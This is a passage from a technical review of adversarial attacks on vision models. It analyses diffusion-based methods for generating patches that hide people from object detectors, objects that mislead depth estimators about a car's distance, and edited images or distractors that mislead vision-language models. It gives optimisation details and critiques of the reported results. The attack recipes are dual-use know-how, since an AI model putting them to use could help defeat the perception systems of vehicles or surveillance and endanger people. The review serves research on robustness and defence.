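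YOLO-World missed 26% of real objects with the prompt "object on the street" and 95% with "obstacle on the street". The hybrids have the higher miss rate in 18 of the 20 cells, often by a wide margin, so Grounding DINO's near tie when the prompt was "object" is not typical. The inexact boxes inflate the hybrids' miss rates by an unknown amount.

A low miss rate can also come with many unmatched boxes. Adding "animal" and "person" to the prompt slightly reduced the number of hybrids that Grounding DINO missed, from 582 to 553, but it also produced about 14 unmatched boxes per image and lowered the area under the curve from 0.659 to 0.110. Some of those boxes may well contain real things, since the reference data label only one object per image.

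No prompt wording was best in every case. At an IoU threshold of 0.1, Grounding DINO scored 0.547 on hybrids with "object on the street" and 0.198 with "something on the street". On NuImages, "something on the street" did better, scoring 0.728 against 0.236.

Other researchers have found the same instability in ordinary photographs. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) used one model to propose objects in 263 images and CLIP to pick the object that best matched a phrase. Small changes in the phrase often changed the choice. The similarity between CLIP's representations of two phrases explained only 34% of the variation in how far the choices diverged. Combining several phrasings, a common remedy, did not improve the results. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) introduces a larger benchmark for this problem, with 1,000 photographs, 30 classes and about six equivalent phrases per class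 on average.

The wording of an operator's prompt may happen to make a model miss an object that nobody designed to evade detection. This can help an attacker, but the attacker usually can't see the prompt, and a success rate measured with one prompt is weak evidence about the rate with another.

### Using a text instruction to limit an attack

A miss rate from random sampling estimates how often a detector fails on objects of that sort, but an attacker wants to cause a particular failure on demand. The attacker could generate many objects and keep only those that the detector misses, but the detector might detect an object selected that way in the next frame. The alternative is to use a model's errors to guide generation.

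Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, take this approach with a method called InSUR. It uses gradients, unlike the random hybrids, but it begins with nothing more than a written instruction. They define the task as follows:

find x ∈ S(Text) such that M(x) ∈ A(Text)

S(Text) is the set of images that actually match the instruction, M is the target model, and A(Text) is the set of outputs that count as wrong. The instruction restricts which images an attack can use, as the norm limit ε did in classic attacks. If the instruction is to draw a canoe, the image can show any canoe in any setting, but it can't be a blur that the target model mislabels.

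Words limit an image much less precisely than a number does. Many different pictures fit "canoe", and the picture the generator is heading towards keeps shifting during denoising, so a change that would fool a classifier early on may be useless by the end. InSUR therefore takes up to four large denoising jumps at each step to get a rough preview of the finished image, runs a substitute model on the preview, and uses that model's gradients to adjust the noisy image. A distance limit keeps the result close to what the generator would have produced without the adjustment.

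An instruction such as "canoe" also leaves out most of the scene, including the water, the bank and the camera angle. In 2D, InSUR weakens the text's influence near the edges of the picture so that the background can vary. In 3D, it renders the object from random viewpoints while optimising it, because the attacker does not know where the camera will be.

Finally, the instruction does not determine which answers count as wrong. Labelling a great white shark "tiger shark", for example, is only a minor error. Hu and colleagues therefore used WordNet's hierarchy to group related labels. For an image of a "boat, specifically, canoe", the attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer is not any kind of boat. They also generated a non-adversarial twin of each image and calculated the success rate only over cases where the target model labelled the twin correctly.

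On this harder 2D task, with ResNet50 as the substitute model, InSUR succeeded 47.9% of the time on average across six classifiers, compared with 34.9% for the best earlier method. ResNet50 was one of the six, so the average doesn't measure only transfer to other models. The preview accounts for much of the gain. With a different substitute model, removing it cut the success rate from 60.1% to 43.3%. When the researchers combined the attacks with random image warping, an older method succeeded more often than InSUR (63.7% against 57.4%) but left noticeable noise in the background.

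The 2D images also fooled some vision-language models on a four-choice question with answers such as "ambulance" and "taxi". The attack, which used a small CLIP model as the substitute, succeeded 35% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 22% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B, about twice the rates without the preview.

The 3D result looks stronger, at 92.2% with the preview and 45.1% without it. Hu and colleagues describe these as the first adversarial 3D objects made from text without a reference object. However, ResNet50 was both the substitute and the target, so this was a white-box attack. ResNet50 also recognised only 21.5% of the non-adversarial 3D objects, and the 92.2% covers only those. In a separate test with new lighting, materials and camera settings, its accuracy on the adversarial objects rose from 7.7% to 20.0%, so the attack weakened but did not disappear.

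No volunteers judged whether the results still matched the instructions. The evidence that they did is indirect, since a classifier recognised the twin and the adversarial version resembled the twin. The structural similarity between the two was about 0.96 out of 1 in 2D but only 0.67 in 3D, so it is less certain that an adversarial 3D object still shows what the text asked for. Measuring the match with CLIP would not have solved the problem. Hu and colleagues found that CLIP's scores for image-text match depended on which substitute model the attack had used, which suggests that the attack can distort those scores too.

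### Objects that distract vision-language models

A generated object can change a vision-language model's answer to a question about a different object in the same image. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok et al., 2025) tested this with 4,050 photographs of single objects such as birds, fish and vehicles. An image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, added one to four other objects. Four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, then had to choose which of nine categories best described the main object.

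The kind of object mattered a great deal here. The most harmful additions were objects that suggested the wrong category, such as a birdcage next to a vehicle, while a birdcage next to a bird did little or no harm. Adding larger objects or more of them also lowered accuracy. These findings are compatible with the street-scene results because Grounding DINO only had to detect that something was there, whereas these models had to decide what it was, and an object's associations can interfere with that decision.

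The models' written reasoning suggests that they go wrong by relying on features of the added objects. For one model, accuracy was close to zero when more than half of the visual features in its reasoning belonged to the added objects, and above 97% when fewer than a fifth did. Blocking the final answer's direct access to the words describing these features improved accuracy, so the words seem to contribute to the error. Telling the models to judge the main object by its own features raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. Identifying the right subject may not be enough either, since *Back to the Question* (2026) reports that irrelevant extra images lowered accuracy even when models correctly identified the relevant one.

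Some of these errors are debatable. In one example, the editor added a tyre to a photograph of a ray, and the model answered "vehicle" because the tyre was more prominent. Reviewers had checked that the original answer still held for the edited pictures, but a person might also hesitate over which object is the "main" one.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, mostly avoid that ambiguity by using exam-style questions with fixed answers. Their dataset, Distract-Bench, draws on three existing collections of questions about mathematics, charts and general knowledge. Annotators first made 100 examples of additions that were true, plausible and irrelevant to the question. GPT-5.5 wrote new editing instructions based on these examples, and OpenAI's image generator GPT-Image2 carried them out. Human experts checked every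 result and kept 506 of the 800 original questions.

Many of the additions are red labels, arrows and circles drawn over a diagram, not objects in a scene. The accuracy losses below are therefore better evidence about misleading annotations than about roadside objects.

| Model | Type | Original images | With distractor | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Base | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
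| MMR1 | Reasoning | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |
| MM-Eureka | Reasoning | 81.6% | 71.9% | 9.7 |
| R1-OneVision | Reasoning | 71.9% | 61.3% | 10.7 |
| Vision-R1 | Reasoning | 77.1% | 66.0% | 11.1 |
| OpenVLThinker | Reasoning | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Base | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Reasoning | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

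The five reasoning models in the first group are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training, and all of them lost more accuracy than the original. The Qwen3-VL pair shows the same pattern, although its two models lost only about 6 and 20 questions. Ordinary damage such as blur and fog affected the base and reasoning models about equally on the same 506 questions, so the extra training did not make the models fragile in general. The newer pair lost less than the older group, and GPT-5 lost less than GPT-4o, so the weakness may be shrinking. GPT-5 was the strongest proprietary model tested, but it was already older than GPT-5.5, which wrote the editing instructions.

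Wrong answers mentioned the distractor much more often than right ones did (53% versus 9% for GPT-5). GPT-5 both mentioned the distractor and answered incorrectly on 11.3% of the questions, but its accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, so it would probably have got many of those questions wrong without the distractor.

Distract-Bench falls between random sampling and a targeted attack. GPT-5.5 was instructed to plan a specific wrong answer for each distractor, but it did not query the models being tested. In one example, the question is how many complete sleep cycles a chart shows, and the right answer is four. The editor added red arrows and the label "5 REM periods", and six of the eight open models answered five. Sun and colleagues report how much accuracy the models lost overall, but not how often the models gave the planned wrong answer, which would measure success at causing a chosen error.

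## How is an object's appearance optimised against a target model?

To cause a chosen error reliably, an attacker usually has to optimise the object against the target model. The generator produces an image of a candidate object, the attacker inserts it into photographs and runs the target model on them, and a loss function computes a score that falls as the model gets closer to the intended error. With white-box access, the attacker can trace gradients back through these steps to one of the generator's inputs, such as the starting latent or the prompt, then adjust that input and generate the image again.

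Published methods differ mainly in what they edit. Those that edit the starting latent or the text were developed for clothing patches that hide the wearer from a detector. The others alter whole photographs to fool a classifier. None makes a free-standing object for a scene, so their success rates don't carry over to such objects. The mathematics, however, is the same whatever shape the image fills.

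### Changing the starting latent

Some samplers add no fresh noise during denoising, so the same starting latent and prompt always produce the same picture. An attacker can therefore adjust the picture by adjusting the latent.

*Diffusion to Confusion*, the 2023 attack that repeatedly added noise to a patch and denoised it, came close to this. Lin and colleagues drew new random noise in every round, which allowed the search to go in more directions, and then used only three denoising steps. Their loss also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. They started from generated pictures because a generator can't reliably represent any given real photograph well.

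*BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) removed that restriction, so the attacker can start from any picture. To find a latent that reproduces the picture, the method runs the denoising steps in reverse, a procedure called DDIM inversion, and records the latent at every step. Denoising from the last of these latents should return the original picture, but in practice the result drifts because of a standard setting that makes pictures follow their prompts more closely. At each step the generator predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, here by a factor of 7.5, so small errors add up. Null-text inversion, a technique from image editing, corrects the drift by adjusting the numbers that represent the empty prompt, separately at each step, until denoising passes through the recorded latents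 again.

Wang and colleagues then change the latent halfway through the usual 50 denoising steps, leaving 25, and call this incomplete diffusion optimisation. When they changed it at the start instead, the picture tended to lose its meaning, because the later steps amplified small changes. In each round they denoise the latent, paste the resulting picture onto people's clothing in training photographs, run the detector, and adjust the latent to lower the loss. No number in the latent may end up more than 0.5 from its starting value.

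To compute its loss, BadPatch averages the detector's confidence over all boxes that overlap a labelled person closely enough, whereas *Diffusion to Confusion* counts only the person detected most confidently in each photograph. Averaging made training steadier and faster.

Tracing the gradient back through 25 runs of the noise predictor would take too much memory. Wang and colleagues avoid this by treating the predicted noise as if it did not depend on the latent. The chain rule then reduces to multiplication by a constant, so the gradient at the halfway latent points in the same direction as the gradient at the finished one. This approximation makes the attack possible on a single graphics card.

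A mask lets the patch take any shape. Before inversion, the mask replaces the background of the reference picture with a solid colour. During the attack, a smaller copy of the mask blocks changes outside the patch's outline. Without the mask, details of the picture became visibly distorted.

Wang and colleagues tested the patches on 288 photographs from INRIA, a standard dataset of people, with confidence and IoU thresholds of 0.5. The patch optimised against the detector YOLOv4-tiny succeeded 79.1% of the time. The same picture succeeded 36.9% of the time before optimisation, and a plain grey patch succeeded 30.0% of the time, presumably because covering part of a person makes detection harder. Optimisation therefore added about 42 percentage points. Against DETR, a detector with a different design, it added only 13.

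### Changing the words

The generator receives a prompt as a list of vectors called embeddings, roughly one per word. An attacker can change an embedding gradually, unlike a word, and the result need not match any real word. *SD-NAE* (2023) fooled image classifiers by adjusting the embedding of a class name.

*Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to patches that hide people from a detector. A generator draws a patch from the prompt "A high quality image of a dog" and a random latent. The attack pastes the patch onto people in photographs and measures the highest confidence with which the detector reports a person. To lower that confidence, it changes only the embedding of "dog" for a number of rounds, then only the latent, and keeps alternating between the two. Changing the embedding can change what kind of thing the picture shows, while changing the latent alters details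 within that kind. The attack clips the latent's values to set limits so that the picture still looks natural.

Yan and colleagues tested the parts separately on INRIA. The table shows the average precision of the YOLOv3 detector, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| What the attack changes | Starting prompt | Patch size (pixels) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | Dog | 256 × 256 | 33.0% |
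| Latent only | Dog | 256 × 256 | 56.5% |
| Both | Dog | 256 × 256 | 22.9% |
| Latent only | Dog | 512 × 512 | 24.2% |
| Latent only | Astronaut riding a horse | 512 × 512 | 25.4% |
| Latent only | Cat on a windowsill | 512 × 512 | 53.9% |
| Latent only | Sunflower field | 512 × 512 | 60.1% |

The last four rows support searching over words, since a badly chosen prompt can more than double the detector's score. In the fourth row, however, doubling the width and height of the patch with the prompt fixed was almost as effective as adding the embedding search at the smaller size. Yan and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion works better at 512 pixels, but they do not report results for the full method at that size. Some of the embedding search's benefit may therefore come from compensating for a resolution that doesn't suit the generator.

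The search also doesn't control what the picture shows, so a patch that starts as a dog can turn into something else. This hardly matters on a T-shirt, but it would matter for an object that has to pass as a traffic cone. An attacker would then need to keep the embedding close to its starting point, and would lose some of the advantage.

### Changing the denoising steps

Guidance leaves the latent and the prompt alone at the start and steers the picture while it forms. The usual derivation begins with Bayes' rule. Let c be a condition that the picture should meet, such as "this is a traffic cone":

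p(z_t | c) = p(c | z_t) · p(z_t) / p(c)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Taking the gradient with respect to z_t then removes p(c), which does not depend on z_t:

∇ log p(z_t | c) = ∇ log p(z_t) + ∇ log p(c | z_t)

The left side is the conditional score, the direction in which a noisy latent becomes more probable among pictures that meet the condition. The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, the ordinary score s. A classifier can supply the second term, the direction in which the condition becomes more likely to hold.

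An attacker changes the condition to "the target model makes the intended error". In practice that means replacing the second term with the gradient of an attack loss L, multiplied by a weight w:

guided score = s − w · ∇ L(ẑ_0)

If L is the negative logarithm of the error's probability and the weight w is 1, this has the same form as Bayes' rule. A larger w favours pictures that cause the error more strongly, even if they are less plausible.

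The loss uses ẑ_0, the predicted clean latent, because target models learn from clean images and may respond unpredictably to noisy ones. Rearranging the noising equation gives this preview, where ᾱ is the share of the original image's variance that remains at step t:

ẑ_0 = (z_t + (1 − ᾱ) · s) / √ᾱ

For example, a latent might hold a single number, z_t = 1, at a step where ᾱ = 0.25 and the score is −0.8. The preview is then (1 − 0.75 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.8. If −∇L is 0.2, raising the number would lower the attack loss L.

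- With a weight of 0.5, the guided score is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7 and the preview becomes 0.95. The score still points down, towards plausible pictures, and the attack has only bent the path.
- With a weight of 5, the guided score is −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2 and the preview jumps to 2.3. The score now points up, so the step leads away from the pictures that the diffusion model rates as plausible.

Late in the process, when ᾱ has risen to 0.81, the same large push moves the preview by only 0.21 instead of 1.5. Attacks that need to preserve a picture tend to act only in the final steps, because guidance there mostly changes details, while earlier guidance can change what the picture shows.

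*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) builds a complete attack on classifiers this way. The attacker picks a true label for the image to show and a wrong label for the classifier to return. At each step, ordinary denoising guided by the true label produces a slightly cleaner image. The attack then adds the gradient of the wrong label's log probability, multiplied by a weight of 0.3 and by the variance of the noise at that step. The variance appears because adding a gradient to the score of a Gaussian distribution shifts its mean by the variance times that gradient.

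The attacker can also supply a reference photograph. A saliency map then marks the regions of the photograph that most influence the classifier's score for the true label, and every step blends a noisy copy of those regions into the picture. After the last step, the attack uses the finished picture's gradient to adjust the starting noise and repeats the process. Three rounds were enough in the experiments. The attack keeps only pictures that the classifier labels as intended.

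ScoreAdv departs from the derivation for classifiers, taking the gradient on the noisy image rather than on the preview. Huang and Tang use the preview only for face recognition, explaining that the target model was trained on clean images, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers.

ScoreAdv fooled ResNet-50 97.6% of the time, and the same images fooled nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average. The best earlier method, AdvDiff, averaged 49.7%, so the gain in transfer is small. ScoreAdv also had the best image-quality scores in its comparison, but that comparison left out AdvDiff, the method closest to it in strength. Raising the guidance weight made the attack stronger, but too high a weight spoiled the images, as in the worked example.

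### Training the generator to meet two preferences

Developers often fine-tune image generators to make pictures that people prefer, which they call preference alignment. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, apply the term to an attack. Their attacker has two preferences, that the picture stays close to a given photograph and that it fools classifiers. They use the term a little loosely, because no one ranks any pictures. Jiang and colleagues found it infeasible to collect pairs of better and worse attacks, so they express each preference as a differentiable formula.

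The method handles the two preferences one after the other. The first stage trains a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen generator, on the single photograph under attack. It repeatedly adds noise to the photograph's latent and trains the LoRA to help the generator predict that noise. Afterwards, the generator tends to reproduce the photograph even after changes to the latent. Without this stage, a small change could produce a different scene.

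The second stage attacks a substitute classifier, in the hope that the result will transfer. It uses the classifier's gradient in two places, to change the starting latent after each complete run and to guide each of the last ten denoising steps. Early previews are inaccurate, so Jiang and colleagues blend each one with the original photograph's latent:

blend = √(1 − ᾱ) · original + (1 − √(1 − ᾱ)) · preview

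At ᾱ = 0.25, the blend is 87% original and 13% preview. The original's share shrinks as the preview improves. The attack also averages gradients over pictures from different steps, randomly changing their size, padding and brightness, to avoid exploiting quirks of the substitute model.

With ResNet-50 as the substitute, this last measure and the step-by-step guidance together raised average success on nine other classifiers from 48.3% to 75.3%. A version with exact gradients reached 88.0%. The 75.3% version used the same kind of shortcut as BadPatch, so the shortcut probably weakens the attack somewhat, though the two versions also used different numbers of denoising steps.

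Jiang and colleagues also tried combining both preferences in a single loss. Giving similarity more weight made the pictures closer to the originals but weakened the attack. They call the underlying problem reward hacking, because the easiest way for the optimiser to fool the classifier is to damage the picture.

A later retest confirms the attack's strength but not its image quality. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with six other attacks that rely on transfer. The version with exact gradients was the strongest, cutting the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 17.7%. But it also had the worst image quality of the attacks without a norm limit, and left visible marks such as a distorted brick wall and scribbles on a racetrack. Chen and colleagues were promoting a competing method,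 so their examples may not be representative, but the quality scores cover all 1,000 test photographs.

### Searching without gradients

That competing method is a black-box attack because it needs only the probabilities that the target classifier returns for each label. It optimises every picture against the target itself, without a substitute.

The attack inverts a photograph over the last five of 20 denoising steps and then denoises it again, pausing after each step to search. The search makes a small random change to the latent, decodes it, sends the image to the classifier, and checks whether the most likely wrong label has become more probable. If S is the logarithm of that label's probability, u_k a random direction and η the size of the change, then averaging over q directions gives an estimated gradient:

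ĝ = (1/q) · Σ [S(z + η u_k) − S(z)] / η · u_k

Each direction counts positively if it helps the attack and negatively if it hurts it. The attack moves the latent according to the signs of ĝ and continues denoising, which smooths the change into natural image content.

With up to 360 queries per photograph, the best of six search methods reduced average accuracy to 21.3%. With up to 720 queries, it reduced accuracy to 12.1%, lower than the strongest transfer attack did. Searches that changed the whole latent at once did much better than those that changed it piece by piece. The worst, which changed one number at a time, left accuracy at 70.8%.

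Chen and colleagues also use the diffusion model itself as a source of guidance. Rearranging the equation from Bayes' rule gives

∇ log p(c | z_t) = ∇ log p(z_t | c) − ∇ log p(z_t)

A diffusion model can estimate both scores on the right, one with a prompt for c and one without, so the attacker can find a direction towards class c without a classifier's gradient. At each step, one extra query identifies the target model's second choice, and the guidance moves the image towards that class. If the second choice for a van were "ambulance", the van would become slightly more like an ambulance.

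This lowered average accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1% at the stronger setting. It also risks changing the correct label, because a van given enough of an ambulance's features becomes an ambulance. The other form of guidance searches for a small change to the original prompt's embedding instead of naming a competing class. It reduced picture quality far less but needed up to 61 more queries per step. Neither form works well without the search over latents. Guidance towards the second choice alone left ResNet-50 at 85.2% accuracy, so making a picture look more like another class is rarely enough to make a classifier choose that class.

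Adversarial training gave little protection against the unguided search, which with 720 queries reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained classifiers from 83.2% to 9.6%. A search that queries the defended model directly does not lose strength the way transfer attacks do when the target differs from the substitute model.

A system that returns only labels would be harder to attack. Chen and colleagues adapted an older label-only method, which left ResNet-50 at 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries, compared with 20.8% for their own method. Many of the adapted method's images were so close to the boundary between two labels that saving them as ordinary 8-bit images restored the correct label. A camera in a car is even harder to attack, because an outside attacker may see no output at all.

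### Does realism cost attack strength?

Yan and colleagues argue that requiring a natural look weakens an attack because it shrinks the set of pictures the attacker can search. In principle this is hard to dispute, since the best picture in the smaller set can't beat the best in the full set. But optimisers don't find the best picture, and the best one against a particular model may do badly against others, so experiments are needed to measure how much realism weakens an attack.

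Wang and colleagues claim that BadPatch performs about as well as the best patches made without regard to appearance. Their comparisons include two such patches, AdvYOLO and T-SEA. The table gives success rates on INRIA, with the detector used for optimisation in the column headings.

| Detector tested | BadPatch (same detector) | BadPatch (YOLOv4-tiny) | T-SEA (YOLOv4-tiny) | AdvYOLO (YOLOv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
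| YOLOv4-tiny | 79.1% | 79.1% | 56.8% | 69.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 70.4% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| YOLOv10s | 66.1% | 27.8% | 61.1% | 35.1% |
| YOLOv12s | 63.7% | 21.0% | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| RT-DETR | 56.3% | 46.5% | 32.1% | 30.6% |

In the first column, BadPatch outperforms AdvYOLO and T-SEA on every detector, but the comparison is unfair because BadPatch had white-box access to each detector in turn. AdvYOLO was optimised against YOLOv2, which was not among the detectors tested, so it had to transfer to all of them. The fairest comparison is between BadPatch and T-SEA when both were optimised against YOLOv4-tiny. BadPatch does clearly better on that detector, but over the ten others in the full results, T-SEA averages 44%, while BadPatch and AdvYOLO each average 38%. T-SEA's lead over BadPatch is very large on the two newest YOLO models.

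So the claim holds when the attacker has the target model. It is much weaker for transfer to other models, where the patch designed for transfer without regard to appearance does better. However, the set-up puts BadPatch at a disadvantage because its patches have irregular outlines, and Wang and colleagues found that even random noise hides people better in a square than in an irregular shape of the same area.

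The choice of measure also affects the ranking. On YOLOv4-tiny, T-SEA's success rate is 22 percentage points lower than that of a natural-looking GAN patch from 2021, but T-SEA lowers average precision slightly more, to 12.2% compared with 13.7%. Success rate is measured at a single confidence threshold, while average precision covers the full range of confidence scores. BadPatch ranks first on both measures and lowers average precision to 9.2%.

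*Diff-NAT* does not directly test its own argument, because its main results include no patch made without a naturalness constraint. In those results, patches found through a wider search beat other natural-looking patches when the attacker optimises against the detector being tested. On YOLOv4-tiny, average precision fell to 9.6%, compared with 17.0% for the best rival. The patches transferred less consistently to other detectors. One optimised on the small version of YOLOv3 left the full version's average precision at 51.0%, while the 2021 GAN patch lowered it to 28.8%.

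With YOLOv4-tiny on INRIA, BadPatch scored 9.2% and *Diff-NAT* scored 9.6%. But the two experiments must have differed in some important way, because the 2021 GAN patch scored 13.7% in Wang and colleagues' test of BadPatch and 23.7% in Yan and colleagues' test of *Diff-NAT*. *Diff-NAT* improved more on that shared baseline, though patch size or image preparation could account for some of the larger improvement.

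*Diff-NAT* also gives some evidence that a better method can improve both strength and appearance. Yan and colleagues asked 45 people to choose the four most natural-looking patches out of 16. All six of their patches ranked in the top nine, and the one optimised against YOLOv3 ranked first, with votes from 34 people. The voters were comparing patches with one another, so even the top-ranked patch may not have looked natural on a shirt.

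Comparisons within a single method are easier to interpret because only one setting changes. The table uses three measures of appearance. Description match is the CLIP similarity between a patch and a written description of the original picture, and higher is better. LPIPS measures the perceived difference from the original photograph, and FID measures the statistical distance between a set of pictures and a set of real photographs. Lower is better for both. The unaltered photographs in the black-box test had an FID of 57.8.

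| Study | Change in the attack | Effect on strength | Effect on appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Optimise the patch a second time (YOLOv5s) | Success rises from 65.6% to 69.9% | Description match falls from 73.2% to 60.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Change the latent instead of the prompt embedding | Success on other models rises from 62.1% to 88.0% | LPIPS rises from 0.09 to 0.23 |
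| Chen and colleagues | Add strong guidance towards the second choice | Accuracy falls from 12.1% to 6.1% | FID rises from 59.6 to 67.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Double the queries per step | Accuracy falls from 21.3% to 12.1% | FID rises from 59.4 to 59.6 |

In the first three rows, a stronger attack comes with a worse-looking picture, and a small gain in strength can come with a larger loss in appearance. The second round of BadPatch gained about 4 points of success and lost 13 points of similarity. In the last row, the attack became stronger by using more information about the target model, with almost no loss in appearance. An attacker with good access to the target can therefore keep more of the realism, while one who has to rely on transfer is more likely to lose some of it.

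## How is an adversarial object made to fit its scene?

A new object has to suit its surroundings as well as look real by itself. People may notice it if it is unusual in that place, is too large for its distance, or has colours and shadows that don't match the scene. Patch attacks on depth estimators had begun to address this before 2025. In *Adversarial Manhole*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) disguised a patch as a manhole cover and mapped it onto the road surface, which produced a relative depth error of 43% in their own tests. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) optimised a patch's shape and position as well as its content, and caused an average depth error of 18 m on a car.

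Chen and colleagues, who generated the fallen leaves and the traffic cone, also let the scene determine what the object is. The attacker needs white-box access to the depth model and has to repeat the whole process for every scene.

### Choosing the place

The attack starts with a photograph and a target in it, such as a parked car. Software divides the photograph into candidate patches, with sizes that depend on the target's distance and extent, and removes or trims any patch that overlaps the target. It then measures how much each patch influences the target's estimated depth. To do this, it adds a small change u to the pixels inside one patch, computes the gradient that shows how to make the depth estimate shift further, adjusts u in that direction, and repeats. The patch's score is the shift at the end:

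score = f(x + u) − f(x)

Here x is the photograph and f is the estimated depth of the target. The objects go in the highest-scoring patches (four by default).

The score is signed, but each step of the search simply makes the shift larger in whichever direction it is already going. If the search happens to bring the target nearer in one patch, that patch falls to the bottom of the ranking, even though a different change there might have pushed the target away. The ranking also doesn't depend on whether anything could plausibly stand in a patch. If the best patch is on a wall or in the middle of a lane, the next stage has to find an object that suits that location.

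Choosing the place this way makes a large difference. Four objects in selected places raised MonoDepth2's estimate of the target's distance by 59%, compared with 12% for four in random places. Even one object in a selected place raised it by 17%. But the random places came from anywhere in the image, so they are a weak comparison. An attacker who simply put objects on the road beside the target might do much better than 12%.

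### Naming and drawing the object

Next, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL takes the photograph and the chosen region and returns a short description of an object that could be there. Chen and colleagues include this step because a diffusion model without a description tends to draw whatever was most common in its training data, which is often eye-catching. The description fixes only the kind of object, while the object's shape, shading and texture depend on the diffusion model and the attack.

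An inpainting model called PowerPaint-v2 then draws the object. It generates the full scene, so the new object can adapt to the light and perspective around it. The attack's loss function is

L = ‖f(z) − λ · f(x)‖²

where z is the scene with the object in it and λ is 2 in all the experiments. The loss is therefore lowest when the depth model places the target at twice its original distance. For a car originally estimated at 20 m, the goal is 40 m. At 20 m the squared error is 400, and at 29.2 m, the average result with four objects, it is about 117.

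The paper defines z as the original photograph with only the object changed, but its pseudocode returns the whole generated scene. If the reported shifts come from generated scenes, small changes outside the object could have contributed to them, and a printed object can't reproduce those changes.

### Filtering the attack gradient

Ordinary guidance subtracts the gradient of the loss from the score. Chen and colleagues found that this often produced implausible textures, because the gradient could push the latent in directions the diffusion model had not learned to handle. They introduced Jacobian vector product guidance (JVPG), which filters the gradient first.

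A Jacobian is a table of numbers that describes how each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Multiplying it by a direction gives the change in the output for a small step in that direction. Let J be the Jacobian of the score s, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the noisy latent z_t. The two forms of guidance, with weight w, are then:

ordinary guidance: s − w · δ

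JVPG: s − w · J δ

A latent contains thousands of numbers, so the full Jacobian J would take a great deal of computation. The product Jδ takes much less. The attacker estimates it by running the score network a second time on a slightly shifted latent and subtracting the second output from the first, because s(z_t − δ) is approximately s(z_t) − Jδ.

To support the filter, Chen and colleagues pushed the latent in the directions that the Jacobian J amplifies most and least. The picture remained coherent in the most amplified direction but filled with disordered artifacts in the least amplified one. They concluded that multiplying by J strengthens the part of the gradient that leads to meaningful changes and weakens the part that leads to noise.

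### Does the explanation hold for a simple case?

A simple calculation, which is not in Chen and colleagues' paper, can check this explanation. Suppose a latent contains two independent numbers, each with a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Among real pictures, the wide feature has a variance of 4 and the narrow feature has a variance of 0.01. Changing the wide feature gives another plausible picture, while a noticeable change to the narrow one gives an implausible picture. A good filter should therefore favour the wide feature.

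At a step where ᾱ = 0.5, half of each feature's variance remains and the noise adds 0.5. The score of a Gaussian with variance v is −z_t/v, so its Jacobian is −1/v. The preview of the clean latent is ẑ_0 = (z_t + (1 − ᾱ) · s)/√ᾱ, and its Jacobian is (1 − (1 − ᾱ)/v)/√ᾱ.

| | Wide feature | Narrow feature |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in real pictures | 4 | 0.01 |
| Variance after noising | 2.5 | 0.505 |
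| Jacobian of the score | −0.4 | −1.98 |
| Jacobian of the preview | 1.13 | 0.014 |
| Product of the two Jacobians | −0.45 | −0.028 |

The score's Jacobian is largest for the narrow feature, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. This makes sense because the score pulls a latent back towards plausible pictures, most strongly against changes that real pictures don't show. Wenliang and Moran (2023), in *Score-based generative models learn manifold-like structures with constrained mixing*, similarly found that denoising in trained diffusion models pushes a latent straight back when it leaves the region of plausible data.

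The preview's Jacobian favours the wide feature by about 81 to 1. JVPG benefits from this because the attack computes its loss on the preview, so δ already contains the preview's Jacobian. Ordinary guidance gets the same benefit when its loss uses the preview. JVPG also multiplies by J, which reduces the ratio to about 16 to 1. At this step, then, JVPG still favours plausible changes, but less strongly than ordinary guidance, the simpler method it is meant to improve on.

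Near the end of denoising, the ratio reverses. At ᾱ = 0.99, ordinary guidance still favours the wide feature by 2 to 1, while JVPG favours the narrow one by about 100 to 1. For a feature with variance σ² in real pictures, the size of the combined factor is

√ᾱ · σ² / (ᾱσ² + 1 − ᾱ)²

which is largest when ᾱσ² equals 1 − ᾱ, meaning that the feature and the noise contribute equally to the latent. In this simple case, JVPG pushes hardest on whatever is just emerging from the noise, which would be broad features early on and fine details later. That might be a useful way to time an attack, and it could explain good results, but it is a different mechanism from the one in the paper.

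Real latents are not Gaussian, and the calculation explains only part of what Chen and colleagues saw. It can explain why pictures were coherent after a push in the most amplified direction, since the denoiser would quickly cancel such a push, but not why a push in the other direction produced artifacts.

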